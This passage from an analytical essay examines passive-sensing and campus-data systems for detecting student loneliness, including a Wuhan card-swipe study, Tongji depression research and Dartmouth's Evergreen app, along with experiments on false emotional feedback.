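*‘Solitude is not thrust upon any lovable person’* criticises this kind of survey research for measuring stigma in detail while hardly explaining which shared beliefs cause it. Interviews and workshops are better at identifying these beliefs. For *The Lonely Campus* (2021), Vytniorgu, Cooper and colleagues held eight workshops with 29 students at the University of Exeter. Students had arrived at university expecting the time of their lives, and some took loneliness as a sign that they were doing something wrong. One said that nobody shares negative feelings because they "aren't cool". Others described a divide between students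 from private and state schools, and a mature student felt "like a leper on campus".

The Exeter students also worried that staff would immediately turn any difficulty they mentioned into a formal problem. Some wanted a friend or a sympathetic listener instead. An automatic flag would create a case file before the student had said anything.

If stigma leads men, or students from one culture, to hide their loneliness more on the questionnaire, the model reproduces that underreporting, and an audit that compares its predictions with the same answers can't detect it. Adler and colleagues could cite evidence that their depression questionnaire works similarly across groups, but the evidence that loneliness scales do so across cultures is weaker.

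### Findings about people who gave no data

Suppose 60 commuters volunteer for a sensing study and the university announces that commuters are lonely. Amina, who also commutes, refused to take part. Her tutor now wonders whether she is coping, and a classmate choosing partners for a project assumes she will be awkward. Nobody collected her data, so nobody broke a promise to her. But refusing did not protect her, because the university would have announced the same thing whatever she decided. Individual consent lets Amina control her own records, but it doesn't let her control what others learn from the records of people like her.

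The announcement can be true on average and still be wrong about Amina. If 20% of commuters are often lonely, compared with 14% of other students, commuters are lonelier as a group, but four out of five are not often lonely. The announcement may also present a different way of living as a problem. *Positive psychology 4.0* warns that systems built on individualistic ideas of wellbeing can treat non-Western ways of life as disorders. A student who spends every evening with her grandparents and cousins might seem socially inactive to a developer.

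One could object that this argument would also count against any survey broken down by group, since such surveys affect people who did not answer them. Few would want to ban research on disabled or mature students for that reason. Avoiding group comparisons can also harm students. Barreto and colleagues list disability, discrimination, poverty and unemployment among the strongest predictors of loneliness, and a university that refuses to look at groups will find it hard to notice such causes. The Exeter mature student complained that people his age had no place to go on campus. A figure showing that many others felt the same could help them get a common room.

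This is a good argument for having group figures, but an anonymous questionnaire provides the same figures at lower risk than passive sensing. If 200 randomly chosen commuters answer and 10% say they are often lonely, the margin of error is about four percentage points. That is accurate enough to decide where to spend money, and the university never learns which 20 students gave that answer.

A model would probably give a worse figure. Suppose 10% of commuters and 10% of residents are lonely. The model has the Doryab error rates for residents, but it wrongly flags 30% of the commuters who are not lonely because it misclassifies their evening behaviour.

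| | Really lonely | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 residents | 100 | 227 |
| 1,000 commuters | 100 | 347 |

The unequal errors would lead the university to the stigmatising conclusion that commuters are much lonelier than residents, when the two groups are equally lonely. Analysts could correct the figures if they knew each group's error rate, but to learn it they would have to ask enough members of each group whether they are lonely, and that survey would already measure the groups' loneliness.

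Supporters of sensing can reply that surveys miss people too. *Understanding sleep and smartphone use in diverse adolescents through passive digital monitoring* argues that passive methods could bring a wider range of young people into research because participants have less to do. This might be true of a student who works nights and ignores university emails. But she would still have to install the app and keep it running, and the Doryab study seems to have lost lonelier students more often than others. Card swipes and Wi-Fi logs would cover her without an app, along with students who would have refused to take part.

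Anonymous surveys do not remove the harm to Amina, because her tutor could still read the same headline about commuters. They also stop being anonymous when a group is very small, such as the three wheelchair users in one department. But a survey can ask students what would help. The university can then announce that the last bus leaves before most societies meet, rather than that commuters are lonely, and it could pay for a later bus without knowing whether Amina is lonely.

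## Reports on systems built or used by universities

A university can learn what its commuter students need only if they answer its questions, but it can analyse its own logs without students' cooperation. Researchers in China have used such logs to list supposedly lonely students without asking any of them how they felt. By contrast, Dartmouth College's Evergreen app collects only the data each student agrees to share. Both teams have published much more about the systems they built or plan to build than about anyone using them, and neither has published a test of whether its system can identify lonely students.

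### A list drawn from campus cards

Liu, Sui and Feng (2023), in *Identification and Modeling of College Students’ Loneliness*, describe a model covering 17,828 undergraduates at one university. They credit the data to a 2019 article by Yu Lin and colleagues about an early warning model for loneliness at Huazhong Normal University, a teacher-training university in Wuhan. The records contained 25 kinds of information, including canteen payments, library entries and whether graduates had found work.

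To identify lonely students, the researchers first looked for those with friends. They searched three months of canteen payments for pairs of people who swiped their cards within five minutes of each other, and counted a pair as friends if they did this more than ten times in the same canteen. They built a second table of friends from library entries in the same way. They found 15,312 people in both tables and 1,932 students in neither, whom they described as suspected of being lonely.

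The rule can easily count strangers as friends. Suppose two students who have never met eat in the same canteen every weekday, each arriving at a random moment between noon and one o'clock. On any one day they have about a 16% chance of paying within five minutes of each other, so over 65 weekdays it would happen about ten times. Nearly half of such pairs would pass the threshold. If everyone arrived within the same half hour, almost all of them would. A student who eats alone at a busy time could therefore be credited with dozens of friends, and the model would not identify her as lonely.

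Liu and colleagues write that they picked several sets of records at random and that all of them reflected real friendships. They don't say how many pairs they checked or how. The check covered students with matches, not the students on the list, who had none.

These 1,932 students rarely used the canteen and library at the same times as anyone else, most likely because they rarely used them at all. Some may have been lonely, but others may have lived with their parents or been away on a teaching placement, which would not be unusual at a university that trains teachers.

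Of the 1,932 students who appeared to have no friends, the researchers removed 1,194, all from the class of 2011, because of "system errors" in their data. That left 738. An adviser who had started calling students from the original list would mostly have been calling people whose records were faulty.

### Why finding a job does not validate the list

Liu and colleagues checked the list by comparing the number of students on it who had failed to find work with the number among students in both tables. Nobody gave these students a loneliness questionnaire. The table shows the figures from this comparison and two counts calculated from them: the 115 students without work on the original list and the 39 among those deleted.

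| Group | Students | Without work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends in both tables | 15,312 | 608 | 4.0% |
| Original list | 1,932 | 115 | 6.0% |
| Deleted from the list | 1,194 | 39 | 3.3% |
| Final list | 738 | 76 | 10.3% |
| All undergraduates | 17,828 | 1,127 | 6.3% |

The gap between 10.3% and 4.0% is too large to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the students on the list were lonely. Students who are seldom on campus may be ill, short of money or close to dropping out. Any of these could make it harder to find a job, and so could produce the same gap even if none of the students were lonely.

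Lonely students can also do well in the job market. *Why I Actually Care About Evergreen.AI* (Roberts, 2026) includes a Dartmouth student's account of a year in which he stopped seeing friends and focused on work. He found it "soul-crushing", but he landed what should have been a dream internship and wore the company's merchandise around campus. A test based on employment would classify him as not lonely.

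The result also depends heavily on the deletion. Before it, students on the list were slightly less likely to be out of work than undergraduates as a whole. Removing faulty records is reasonable, but the comparison group still has 15,312 people, so the researchers seem to have removed members of the class of 2011 only from the list. If that class graduated in a good year for jobs, as the 3.3% suggests, the deletion would have widened the gap even if friendship were unrelated to employment.

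The counts have another problem. If we subtract the students who had friends in both the canteen and the library, and those who had friends in neither, from the total, 584 remain who had friends in only one of the two. The same subtraction for students without work leaves 404. This would mean that 69% of the students with friends in only one place failed to find a job, which is hard to believe. The 15,312 may include some people who were not undergraduates, or the figures may come from different versions of the data.

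Liu and colleagues trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 25 indicators such as gender, ethnicity, family income and library visits. The tree predicts whether graduates find work, not whether they are lonely. Even for employment, its accuracy would have to beat a baseline of 93.7%, the share of students who found jobs.

The paper defends the use of card data on the grounds that people give socially acceptable answers to questionnaires. This is a fair worry, since lonely students may well hide their loneliness. But unemployment is a much worse measure of loneliness than a questionnaire, because it isn't about relationships. The university could have given a loneliness scale to 200 students on the list and 200 others. If the list worked, the two groups' scores should have differed clearly, even with some dishonest answers.

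Liu and colleagues say the purpose was to identify lonely people so that college leaders could offer them psychological and employment support. They do not report that anyone received such support, or that the university told students about the list. *An Applied Research of Big Data in the Work of Higher Education* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) also uses finding lonely students as its example of what universities could do with big data. Neither publication is evidence that Chinese universities routinely do this.

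### Asking students at Tongji University

A team at Tongji University in Shanghai asked students about depression but not loneliness. In *The Role of Campus Data in Representing Depression Among College Students*, Mei, Xu and colleagues (2020) linked 466 students' answers on the Zung scale, a 20-item depression questionnaire, to 121 features from one semester of campus records, including meals, library visits, exam results and the times when students entered and left their dormitories.

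The team told students on the first page of the questionnaire which data it would use, from what period and why. The university's administrators ran the researchers' code and gave them only the finished features, without names or home addresses. The team also excluded students who never bought breakfast in a campus canteen, since they might live off campus, whereas the Wuhan method could have put them on its list.

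Mei and colleagues used a measure of shared meals much like the one in Wuhan. They counted how often each pair of students swiped within 250 seconds of each other in a canteen, then kept each student's five highest counts. The count with the most frequent partner averaged 42.3 for students who scored as depressed and 47.6 for the others. The difference is statistically significant, but the groups overlap so much that a randomly chosen student who scored as depressed has a lower count than a randomly chosen student from the other group only about 57% of the time.

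No single feature comes close to identifying a depressed student. The correlation with the depression score was about −0.10 for shared meals, −0.17 for leaving the dormitory between nine and ten in the morning, and 0.13 for irregular breakfast times. Among first-year students, it reached 0.20 for the number of failed courses, which accounts for 4% of the variation in the score. Some of the associations are real, though, because 25 features differed significantly between the groups and chance alone would produce about six.

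Even the small difference in shared meals may have little to do with whether students ate with others. On ordinary days, the depressed students had about 11% fewer canteen meals than students who were not depressed, and their count of meals shared with their most frequent partner was also about 11% lower. A student who skips meals will be matched less often with everyone, whether she normally eats with friends or alone. The counts also fell only slightly from the most frequent partner to the fourth, from 47.6 to 42.0 among the non-depressed students. This could mean that groups of roommates ate together, or that the measure counted many strangers in the same queue as meal partners.

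Mei and colleagues conclude that machine learning might be able to predict depression from campus data, but they did not build a model or test one on new students. They discuss the risks more carefully than most, warning that managers might avoid giving scholarships to students flagged as depressed because they expect those students to perform poorly. In the Tongji sample, 10.2% of depressed students had applied for a poverty subsidy, compared with 4.9% of the others. A model that used such applications would more often flag poor students, who can least afford to lose a scholarship.

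The researchers propose restricting the system to mental health staff and having a counsellor contact the student directly, so that teachers and classmates never learn of it. They also propose adding random noise to the data before researchers receive them. This would protect students' privacy from researchers but not from the counselling service, which needs to know whom to call.

They accept that some students would refuse permission and that the system would then miss some depressed students. They plan to respond by reducing the stigma of mental illness on campus and explaining how the system works. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem only because they never describe asking anyone for permission.

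### Alerts for staff

Vendors have proposed similar uses of campus data in Britain. Sloan (2022), in *Joined-up student data and AI can combat loneliness on campus*, cites a survey in which one in four UK students said they felt lonely most or all of the time. Iain Sloan worked for Ellucian, which sells software to universities. He wants universities to combine records from accommodation, departments, libraries, support services and, where practical, extracurricular activities. If a student suddenly stopped watching recorded lectures or going to the debating society, the system would automatically alert their instructors and the student services team.

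Sloan admits there may be no cause for concern in such cases, but argues that early contact could help a great deal. It might help a student who has just withdrawn from everything, but students often drop activities because they have exams or have found something they like better. If 2% of students did so each week, a university with 10,000 students would get 200 alerts a week. The system would also miss a new student who has never joined anything, since she has no activities to drop. Sending the alerts to instructors is what the Tongji researchers wanted to prevent.

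The article is an opinion piece, and Sloan names no university that has tried such alerts for loneliness. But at least one college already collects data that they could use. The Markup's *He Wanted Privacy. His College Gave Him None* (2023) examined Mt. San Antonio College, a community college in California with more than 26,000 students, and found homework trackers, exam software and licence plate readers. A college with these systems could start looking for socially withdrawn students by combining the records, without new equipment.

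### Evergreen at Dartmouth

Dartmouth announced Evergreen in October 2025. Andrew Campbell, the computer scientist who led Dartmouth's StudentLife study, runs the project with Lisa Marsch and Nicholas Jacobson of the college's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. According to Dartmouth's *Announcing Evergreen, an AI Tool for Student Well-Being* (2025), the aim is to use "rich, passive-sensor data" to support students before their struggles become clinical problems.

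The app has a chatbot called Evie, which takes students through short modules on topics such as sleep, nutrition and exercise. Students can use it without sharing any passive data. The data they can choose to share include sleep, heart rate, physical activity, location and assignments. *Is There an Algorithm for Happiness?* (2026), an article in the Dartmouth magazine Vitals, also lists dining-hall swipes. Evergreen's website shows a screen with a separate choice for each permission, so a student could give the app access to her sleep data but not her location.

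Campbell has said that the app could go further. He told Time's newsletter in 2025 that "Evergreen might sense you're feeling lonely" and then suggest coffee with a particular friend because this was known to work for that student. He made almost the same remark in Vitals six months later.

The suggestion would require the app to recognise loneliness from behaviour, which the models tested on volunteers do not do reliably, and to learn what helps this particular student. Suppose she rates her loneliness every day from 0 to 100, her ratings typically vary by 20 points around her average, and coffee with one friend lowers them by 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect by the usual statistical standard, the app would need ratings from about 63 days with coffee and 63 without, but a Dartmouth term lasts only ten weeks. She may also arrange coffee mostly on days when she already feels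 well, in which case the app would wrongly attribute her good mood to seeing her friend.

The app could learn faster by applying what works for other students to one student, but its advice would then no longer be based on what it had learned about her. It would also need data on whom she met, so her data would include people who may not have installed the app or agreed to anything.

Roberts, the student with the dream internship, took a job on the Evergreen project. In his first year as a student, he went out all the time but still felt that he had not found his people. A model that treated evenings out as a sign of company would have missed his loneliness. Later he almost stopped going out, and was lonely then too. He began to feel better after hearing a colleague's script about doing something you normally enjoy even when you don't feel like it. He went for a run, and later got back in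 touch with old friends. This is one person's account, but the advice helped him without any sensor detecting that he was lonely.

Evergreen also lets students signal that they are open to meeting others for a meal, through a setting that Jaime Graft, a student who worked on the app, helped to build. Because students turn the setting on themselves, the app doesn't have to infer from their dining-hall swipes that they would like company, and students who are happy eating alone can leave it off.

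### Delays and a trial without results

Dartmouth planned to finish the first chatbot by December 2025 and begin trials early in 2026. By July 2026, the app had only just entered its first round of testing, with 15 students, according to LearningWell's *Digital Wellbeing at Dartmouth*. The team expected about 200 in the autumn. In September 2026, Evergreen's announcements page still invited students to join a waitlist and listed no launch or trial results.

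Accounts differ on whether Evergreen uses generative AI, the kind that composes its own replies. Vitals and Evergreen's home page both describe it as generative. But Marsch told student senators in January 2026, "It's not generative AI", according to *DSG Senators consider solutions to student mental health ‘crisis’* (2026) in The Dartmouth, the student newspaper.

The accounts probably differ because people are describing different versions. The version now in testing uses scripts that students wrote and experts reviewed, and the team is developing a generative version alongside it. Dartmouth first said the generative chatbot would enter testing at the end of 2026, but LearningWell reports that testing will not start before 2027. The Dartmouth's *World's first campus wellness AI under development at Dartmouth* (2025) reported that a language model would be fully integrated in 2028.

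The difference between a scripted chatbot and one that lets students type freely matters to anyone deciding whether to sign up. In the scripted version, students choose from prepared messages, which limits both what the chatbot can get wrong and what students can reveal. A student who can type freely may tell the chatbot that she has no friends, which would be far better evidence of loneliness than her step count, and much more sensitive.

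The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health plans a randomised trial of the scripted version with 198 students, followed by a study of the generative version with 600. If half of the 198 get the app, the trial has a good chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.4 standard deviations, or about four points on the 20-item UCLA scale given the spread of scores in the Doryab study. It could easily miss a smaller benefit. *Smartphone App to Address Loneliness Among College Students*, a pilot trial of another student app called Nod, found no effect in its full sample but some benefit for vulnerable students.

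If students do better with Evergreen, the benefit might come from the sleep modules or the meal setting rather than the passive data. To find out whether the sensing helps, the researchers would have to give some students the same app with the sensors turned off, but the published plan doesn't mention such a group. It also doesn't mention comparing the app's estimates with students' own reports of loneliness, which would be the only direct test of Campbell's claim.

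Evergreen's supporters cite a clinical trial of Therabot, but it provides little evidence about whether Evergreen will work. Therabot is a generative therapy chatbot that Jacobson and Michael Heinz, another leader of Evergreen, developed at Dartmouth. Its users' depression symptoms fell by 51% on average in the trial. Evergreen's leaders insist that Evergreen is not therapy, and its first version is not generative.

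### Who can see the data

Marsch told the student senators that students would control their data "in a really granular way" and that Dartmouth administrators would have no access to it. According to the college's announcement, nobody outside the development team can reach the servers. These commitments go well beyond anything Liu and colleagues describe. Still, more than 300 students have worked on Evergreen. Most of the publicly described student jobs involve writing or reviewing content, and nothing indicates that these students can see anyone's data. But a student considering sharing her location would reasonably want to know whether any classmates are on the team with access to it.

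Jacobson told The Dartmouth in 2025 that the project was not an effort to collect data on students, and that the team would try to process personal data and then delete it. The team would run open-source models on a server bought by Dartmouth and kept at a contracted site, so that no prompts went to commercial firms.

Deleting data promptly seems hard to reconcile with an app that learns over months which friend cheers a student up. The website also shows a monthly calendar of moods and a chart comparing sleep with grades across a term. The app could delete the raw data and keep only summaries, or store the history on the student's own phone. Students would need to know which, because a summary can reveal more than the data behind it. A stored note that Ruth is often lonely on Sundays would embarrass her more than a file of her Sunday step counts.

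Evergreen will also show users campus-wide trends, such as how long their peers sleep or how gym visits change during exams. The promise that administrators can't see a student's data may not cover these averages. They are harmless when thousands of people contribute, but with 15 testers, or a handful of users in one hall, it might not be hard to guess who is sleeping much less.

### Student objections

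Students started criticising Evergreen soon after the announcement. In *Evergreen?*, a column in The Dartmouth, Moyse called it dangerous to students and ethically troubling. An anonymous student from a campus technology lab told the newspaper that nobody had settled who would be liable if a chatbot gave harmful advice, and that many people don't realise what a user agreement lets a company collect. Jacobson gave the assurances about deletion and commercial firms in reply to such privacy concerns, but did not settle the question of liability.

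At the January meeting, student government officer Vani Miglani asked about hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Heinz answered that the team would limit what the app could do and direct students with serious problems to other help. This answer is fairly strong for the scripted version, because experts have reviewed its replies in advance, but the generative version will have to do well in testing to justify the same confidence.

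A newspaper column promoting the app then damaged the project's case. *Why Evergreen.AI Deserves A Chance* (Roberts, 2025), published in The Dartmouth in November 2025, assured readers, among other things, that the app was not designed to collect data. Roberts later told the editors that Evergreen had paid him to draft the column and that the college's communications staff had helped to shape it. *Dartmouth Ran a PR Sting on Its Own Students* (Kenyon, 2026), a harsh column by a retired local journalist, puts the payment at $81.25. Marsch replied that paying employees for press work was standard practice. A communications official said that her staff had offered only advice, but Roberts remembered the editing as "like we were all writing it together".

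The column disclosed that Roberts worked on Evergreen, but not that the project had paid him to write it or that the communications staff had helped. People deciding whether to share their location and sleep data need to trust what they read about the app. The sum was small, and Roberts says he still mostly agrees with what he wrote. New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) described the episode as a "mini controversy".

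In May 2026, The Dartmouth reported in *‘It’s free money’* that four current or former student employees had used AI to write some of the training dialogues, which Evergreen's rules required students to write themselves. One reviewer gave an employee's AI-written dialogue four out of five and another gave it three, and nobody flagged it. Marsch first said that the project would act on any violation it discovered. She later told LearningWell that the AI use might not be much of a problem, because peers and experts reviewed everything so carefully.

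She has a point about safety, since an expert can reject bad advice about sleep whoever wrote it. But the project's main argument for building its own app was that it would draw on the real voices of Dartmouth students. James Dobson, a former adviser on AI to the college's provost, also warned that training on AI-written text can make a model less responsive to the variety of things people say. That could matter a good deal for the generative version, because lonely students describe their loneliness in different ways.

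Other students object to the cost. In *Evergreen.AI Is Not Good For Dartmouth*, Ribble (2026) argues that the app is a poor investment and would rather see the money go to in-person care. By July 2026 Dartmouth had raised $7 million of a planned total of roughly $16 million. Marsch answers that the app is for prevention across the whole student body, while the counselling centre treats people who are already ill. This division is reasonable if the app works as prevention, which the trials have yet to show. Dartmouth has also expanded its clinical staff since 2023, so it is not funding the app in place of all other care.

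Asli Tavasli, a student developer on the project, offers perhaps the best argument for sensing. One of her closest friends was depressed, hardly left their room and barely got through the days, and Tavasli learned of it only months later. A phone that stayed in one dormitory room for most of a week would have recorded a sign that she missed. But under Evergreen's rules, the friend would have had to install the app and share their location first. A campus-card system would not have needed the friend's agreement, and it would have put them on the same list as the students who were living with their parents.

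## Experiments on telling people what they feel

Campbell imagines Evergreen detecting that a student feels lonely and suggesting coffee with a friend. Such models are often wrong, so an app like that would tell some contented students that they seem lonely, and they might believe it. The closest experiments mostly concern stress, mood and sleep, though in one well-known series psychologists told students that they would end up alone. In several of these experiments the researchers made up the feedback, so any effect must have come from receiving it and not from its accuracy.

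### A mood meter that moved at random

For *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Springer, Hollis and Whittaker built a web page with a text box and a gauge called the E-meter. They asked people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally, and told them an algorithm was assessing how positive or negative the writing was. In fact, the gauge moved slightly up or down at random for every word longer than four letters, and drifted slowly towards one end.

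Twelve people tried it. Four were the researchers' contacts, who used it while the team was adjusting the design, and eight were volunteers from Reddit. Their median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate", and nearly twice as many rated it accurate as inaccurate.

These ratings are weaker evidence of gullibility than they look. If someone's week was mostly good or mostly bad, a gauge that drifts at random will land on the correct side half the time, and that person would then have good reason to call it accurate. With twelve people, "nearly twice as many" could mean seven against four. Even if every user judged the gauge fairly, about 27% of such studies would produce a split at least that favourable by chance. The team also had no comparison group that knew the gauge was random.

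The users' comments are more revealing, because some came from people whose reading did not match their mood. One excused the gauge with "I did not give it enough to work with." Another thought the writing alone deserved a nearly neutral score, but added that the week had been emotionally hard, as if the gauge had detected this. Three of the twelve made comments like these. One user typed "father" and then "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and thought the reason was obvious, although two rises in a row would happen by chance about one time in four.

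These users could at least type a word and see what happened. A student could not easily test a loneliness app, because its output might depend on two weeks of sleep, movement and screen use.

Explaining how a system works does not reliably solve the problem. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied an emotion detector that actually analysed what people wrote. Showing users more of how it worked made some think it was more accurate and others think it was less accurate.

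### One signal with different names

In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and her colleagues gave 64 people feedback based on real measurements of electrodermal activity, the changes in the skin's electrical conductance that come with sweating. One version of the system presented the signal as a sign that the wearer was "alert and engaged", another presented it as a sign that the wearer was "stressed", and a third gave no interpretation.

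The description significantly influenced how people judged their own emotions. Users tried to test the system but still deferred to it, and some overrode their own judgement because they believed it had privileged information about their feelings. If each person saw only one version, each group had about 21 people, and two groups would have to differ by about 0.6 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. The true effect could be smaller, because small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it.

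This experiment matters for loneliness because the feedback could mislead people even if the sensor was accurate. A phone may correctly record that a student spent four evenings in her room, but the developer decides whether the app calls this "time to recharge" or "social withdrawal", and that choice could affect how she feels about those evenings.

Some people also want a device to tell them what they feel. The same project surveyed 188 people, many of whom expected emotion trackers to measure their feelings objectively. Hollis (2018), in *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’*, quotes a respondent who wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions". People who have this difficulty might benefit most from a good tracker, but they would also be the least able to notice if it was wrong.

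Hollis's dissertation includes two later experiments with less worrying results. In the first, people solved maths problems against the clock while a wristband vibrated, supposedly to indicate stress. Some read that the aim was to reduce stress, and some of these were also given a relaxation technique. Others read that the aim was accurate self-knowledge, and the rest were given no aim. In the second experiment, people recorded their moods for 21 days in an app that encouraged either positivity or self-knowledge, while a control group only answered questionnaires before and after.

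Hollis had expected that pressure to improve would make people feel worse, but wellbeing did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. The exam experiment could not show whether the vibrations themselves were stressful, because everyone received them. The 21-day study included a group without the app, so it is some evidence that ordinary mood tracking does little harm.

But some earlier studies that Hollis reviews found less reassuring results. In one, people who received automatic feedback on their stress reported more stress than people who received no feedback. In another, people with bipolar disorder who used a monitoring app had more depressive symptoms at the end than a control group. People with depression who reported their mood daily by text message also got worse relative to controls. A university app would have users with these conditions, so a trial that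 recruits only healthy volunteers could miss the people the app might harm.

### False heartbeats and sleep scores

EmotionCheck, which Jean Costa and colleagues presented in 2016, used false feedback to calm people by giving them a pulse slower than their real heartbeat. In *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) cite EmotionCheck and a similar system, BoostMeUp, as evidence that such feedback can reduce anxiety and improve performance under pressure.

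People may not have to believe anything about their hearts for this to work. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 50 people wore a wristband called doppel while preparing a speech for an unfamiliar audience. The researchers told all of them that it would monitor their blood pressure. For half of them it stayed off, and for the other half it vibrated like a heartbeat slower than their resting rate. Anxiety rose significantly less in the group that felt the vibration. Since they were told only that the wristband measured blood pressure, the rhythm itself may have soothed them. EmotionCheck is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that telling people something false about their bodies changes how they feel.

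Research on artificial heartbeats has also produced conflicting results. Keio University (2021) suggests that people may respond differently because they vary in how well they sense their own bodies. Kim and colleagues gave 30 people real heartbeat vibrations, sham ones or none during frightening and funny film clips. The real vibrations seemed to reduce emotional disturbance during the frightening clips, but the effect was no longer significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The vibrations mainly affected arousal, or how worked up people felt, and less so how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was. Loneliness is defined by its unpleasantness, so even a reliable effect on arousal might not carry over to it.

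A false sleep score is closer to what a wellbeing app would show. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, randomly gave 54 healthy sleepers a good or poor score and told them it reflected how they usually slept. The researchers measured how active people's minds were before sleep, straight after the feedback and a week later. They found no effect of the poor score on this or on how well people thought they slept. With about 27 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect smaller than three quarters of a standard deviation. Still, it is good evidence that a bad score from a device does not always upset a healthy person.

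### Newer devices and AI systems

More recent studies mostly observe people using imperfect systems instead of deceiving them. In *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), smartwatch users trusted their own judgment when they were certain how they felt, but they sometimes worried when the data suggested they were doing worse than they thought. Data more positive than they expected made some feel better, while a few felt that the watch had invalidated their negative emotions. The sample was too small to show how common these reactions are.

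*WatchGuardian* (2025) tested a smartwatch system that uses AI to recognise habits its wearers want to stop, such as touching their faces. When the watch made mistakes, one user at first "tried to look for reasons elsewhere", much as the E-meter users had. Several people described the AI as having a presence or even a soul. Three also felt that it vibrated more strongly than a simpler, rule-based version.

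*MEM-STRESS* (2026) compared a stress-management chatbot that had data from a ring with one that did not. One user remarked that the chatbot "was scanning physical state" as well as reading text. Another noticed that it had mistaken runs for swimming. People can catch that kind of error because they remember going for a run, but a student has no such memory to check when an app tells her that she seemed lonely over the past fortnight.

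### Told that they would end up alone

*Rejected and alone* (Baumeister, 2005) describes experiments in which participants received a forecast about their relationships. They first took a personality test and received their real extraversion score, which made the rest of the feedback more believable. The experimenter then added a prediction chosen at random. In the key condition, participants heard that their friends would drift away, that they might have a brief marriage or two, and that they would spend more and more of their lives alone.

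Other participants were told that they would always have people around who cared about them, told that they would have a painful life full of accidents, or told nothing about their future. The accident forecast was a good control because it was also bad news. If only the people given the lonely forecast behaved differently, bad news alone could not explain the difference.

Twenge, Baumeister and colleagues (2001) gave some participants this forecast in the aggression experiments reported in *If you can't join them, beat them*. They told other participants that the rest of their group had rejected them. Excluded participants gave a harsher job evaluation to someone who had insulted them and blasted a target with louder noise. According to HealthDay, the students who evaluated a researcher believed their answers would help decide whether she was hired. Baumeister adds that exclusion did not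 increase aggression towards a new person who offered friendly praise.

The excluded people also helped less. When the experimenter spilled a jar of pencils, they picked up less than one on average, while people in the control conditions, including those expecting a life of accidents, picked up eight or nine. The excluded people also did worse at logical reasoning and at drawing inferences from a passage, but they memorised nonsense syllables and answered general-knowledge questions as well as anyone else.

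Baumeister's team expected the forecast to cause distress, which would then cause the bad behaviour. But participants reported hardly any emotion, even though the team tried more than half a dozen measures. If a loneliness label worked the same way, it could make students less kind without upsetting them, and a developer who asked only whether it had upset them would wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

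The effects are probably much smaller than the team reported, though. In *Three Unsuccessful Attempts to Replicate the Effects of Social Exclusion*, Ng, Leung and colleagues (2020) repeated two of the original experiments in three studies with 249, 250 and 182 people. One original had found that exclusion reduced helping by 2.16 standard deviations, and the other that it increased people's interest in connecting with others by 1.14. None of the three studies replicated the original findings, and their effects were generally between 0.12 and 0.25.

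With an effect of 2.16, a random excluded person would be less helpful than a random person from the control group about 94% of the time. With an effect between 0.12 and 0.25, such a pair would differ in the expected direction only 53 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Even the smallest replication would very probably have detected an effect of half a standard deviation.

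Replications can fail for reasons other than a flaw in the original research, as Baumeister, Bushman and Tice (2023) argue in *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology*. For example, a forecast that frightened American students in the 1990s may have seemed less believable at the University of Hong Kong, where Ng's team works. But psychologists would have to show that such a difference explains the failures. Ng and colleagues did not test aggression or reasoning, so the original findings on those outcomes could be more reliable. But those findings came from the same research group using the same kinds of procedure, so it would be unwise to design a policy around them.

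Even if the original effects were real, an app's label should do less harm than the forecast in these experiments, for three reasons. The forecast covered a participant's entire life, while an app would describe the past week or two. The forecast was also about ending up alone, which is closer to social isolation than to loneliness. Finally, a psychologist delivered it in person after what looked like a proper test, which is harder to dismiss than a notification.

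In two other respects, an app might have a stronger effect than the experiments did. It could repeat its label every week, and it could gain credibility much as Baumeister's team did, because a student who sees that her step count and bedtimes are right may trust the loneliness estimate beside them. Research ethics also normally require psychologists to tell deceived participants afterwards that the feedback was false, so participants should believe the forecast only briefly. A developer cannot do the same for students, because nobody knows which of the app's labels are false.

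### How a loneliness label could mislead a student

Suppose Ruth is content with two close friends and a lot of time alone, and her app rates her loneliness as "high". The experiments make it plausible that she would start to doubt herself. Hollis's team showed that a system's description can change how people judge their emotions during a session, and that some people defer to it. But the team studied stress and engagement, and the smartwatch users who felt certain of their emotions trusted themselves. It is conjecture that a loneliness rating would have the same effect, or that the doubt would last.

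The conjecture is worth taking seriously because the label could make Ruth wonder whether two friends are enough. If she came to want more, she really would be lonely, and her next questionnaire would match the app's label.

This would make a harmful app look more accurate. In the earlier example where 1,000 of 10,000 students were lonely, the Doryab model wrongly flagged 1,503. If one in ten of these came to see themselves as lonely because of the label, about 150 false alarms would look correct, and the model's apparent positive predictive value would rise from 34% to 40%. To detect the problem, researchers would have to hide the label from a random half of the flagged students and compare the two halves later.

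A system could also wrongly tell a lonely student that they are fine. The student might be reassured, since smartwatch users have reported feeling better after seeing data more positive than they expected. A false "fine" may even be more persuasive than a false alarm, because Hollis reports that users of such systems strongly prefer positive information and doubt the accuracy of negative information about themselves. However, nobody in these studies was deciding whether to seek help for loneliness, so the idea that a false "fine" would stop a student from calling a friend or a counsellor is conjecture.

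If the app displays "fine", a student who knows that she is lonely may instead feel dismissed, as a few of the smartwatch users did, and stop using the app. Never displaying "fine" might not avoid both problems, because students who know that the app sends a message when it detects loneliness would probably interpret the absence of a message as good news.

Finally, a student might change her behaviour to satisfy the measure. Some E-meter users added positive words to see whether the gauge would rise, but they were only playing with it. Participants in Hollis's research have worried that systems would pressure them not to feel a certain way. Students attach some shame to loneliness, so they would have a motive to improve a loneliness score, but none of these experiments tested whether they would try.

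Students could easily manipulate the data. A student who learned that the app treats nearby Bluetooth devices as company could take her phone to a crowded café every afternoon. In the Texas study, however, students were more likely to feel lonely when more devices were nearby, so she might raise her score and feel worse. She could also leave the phone in a friend's room. If many students did this, the features would lose whatever connection they had with loneliness, and the model would need retraining on new questionnaires.

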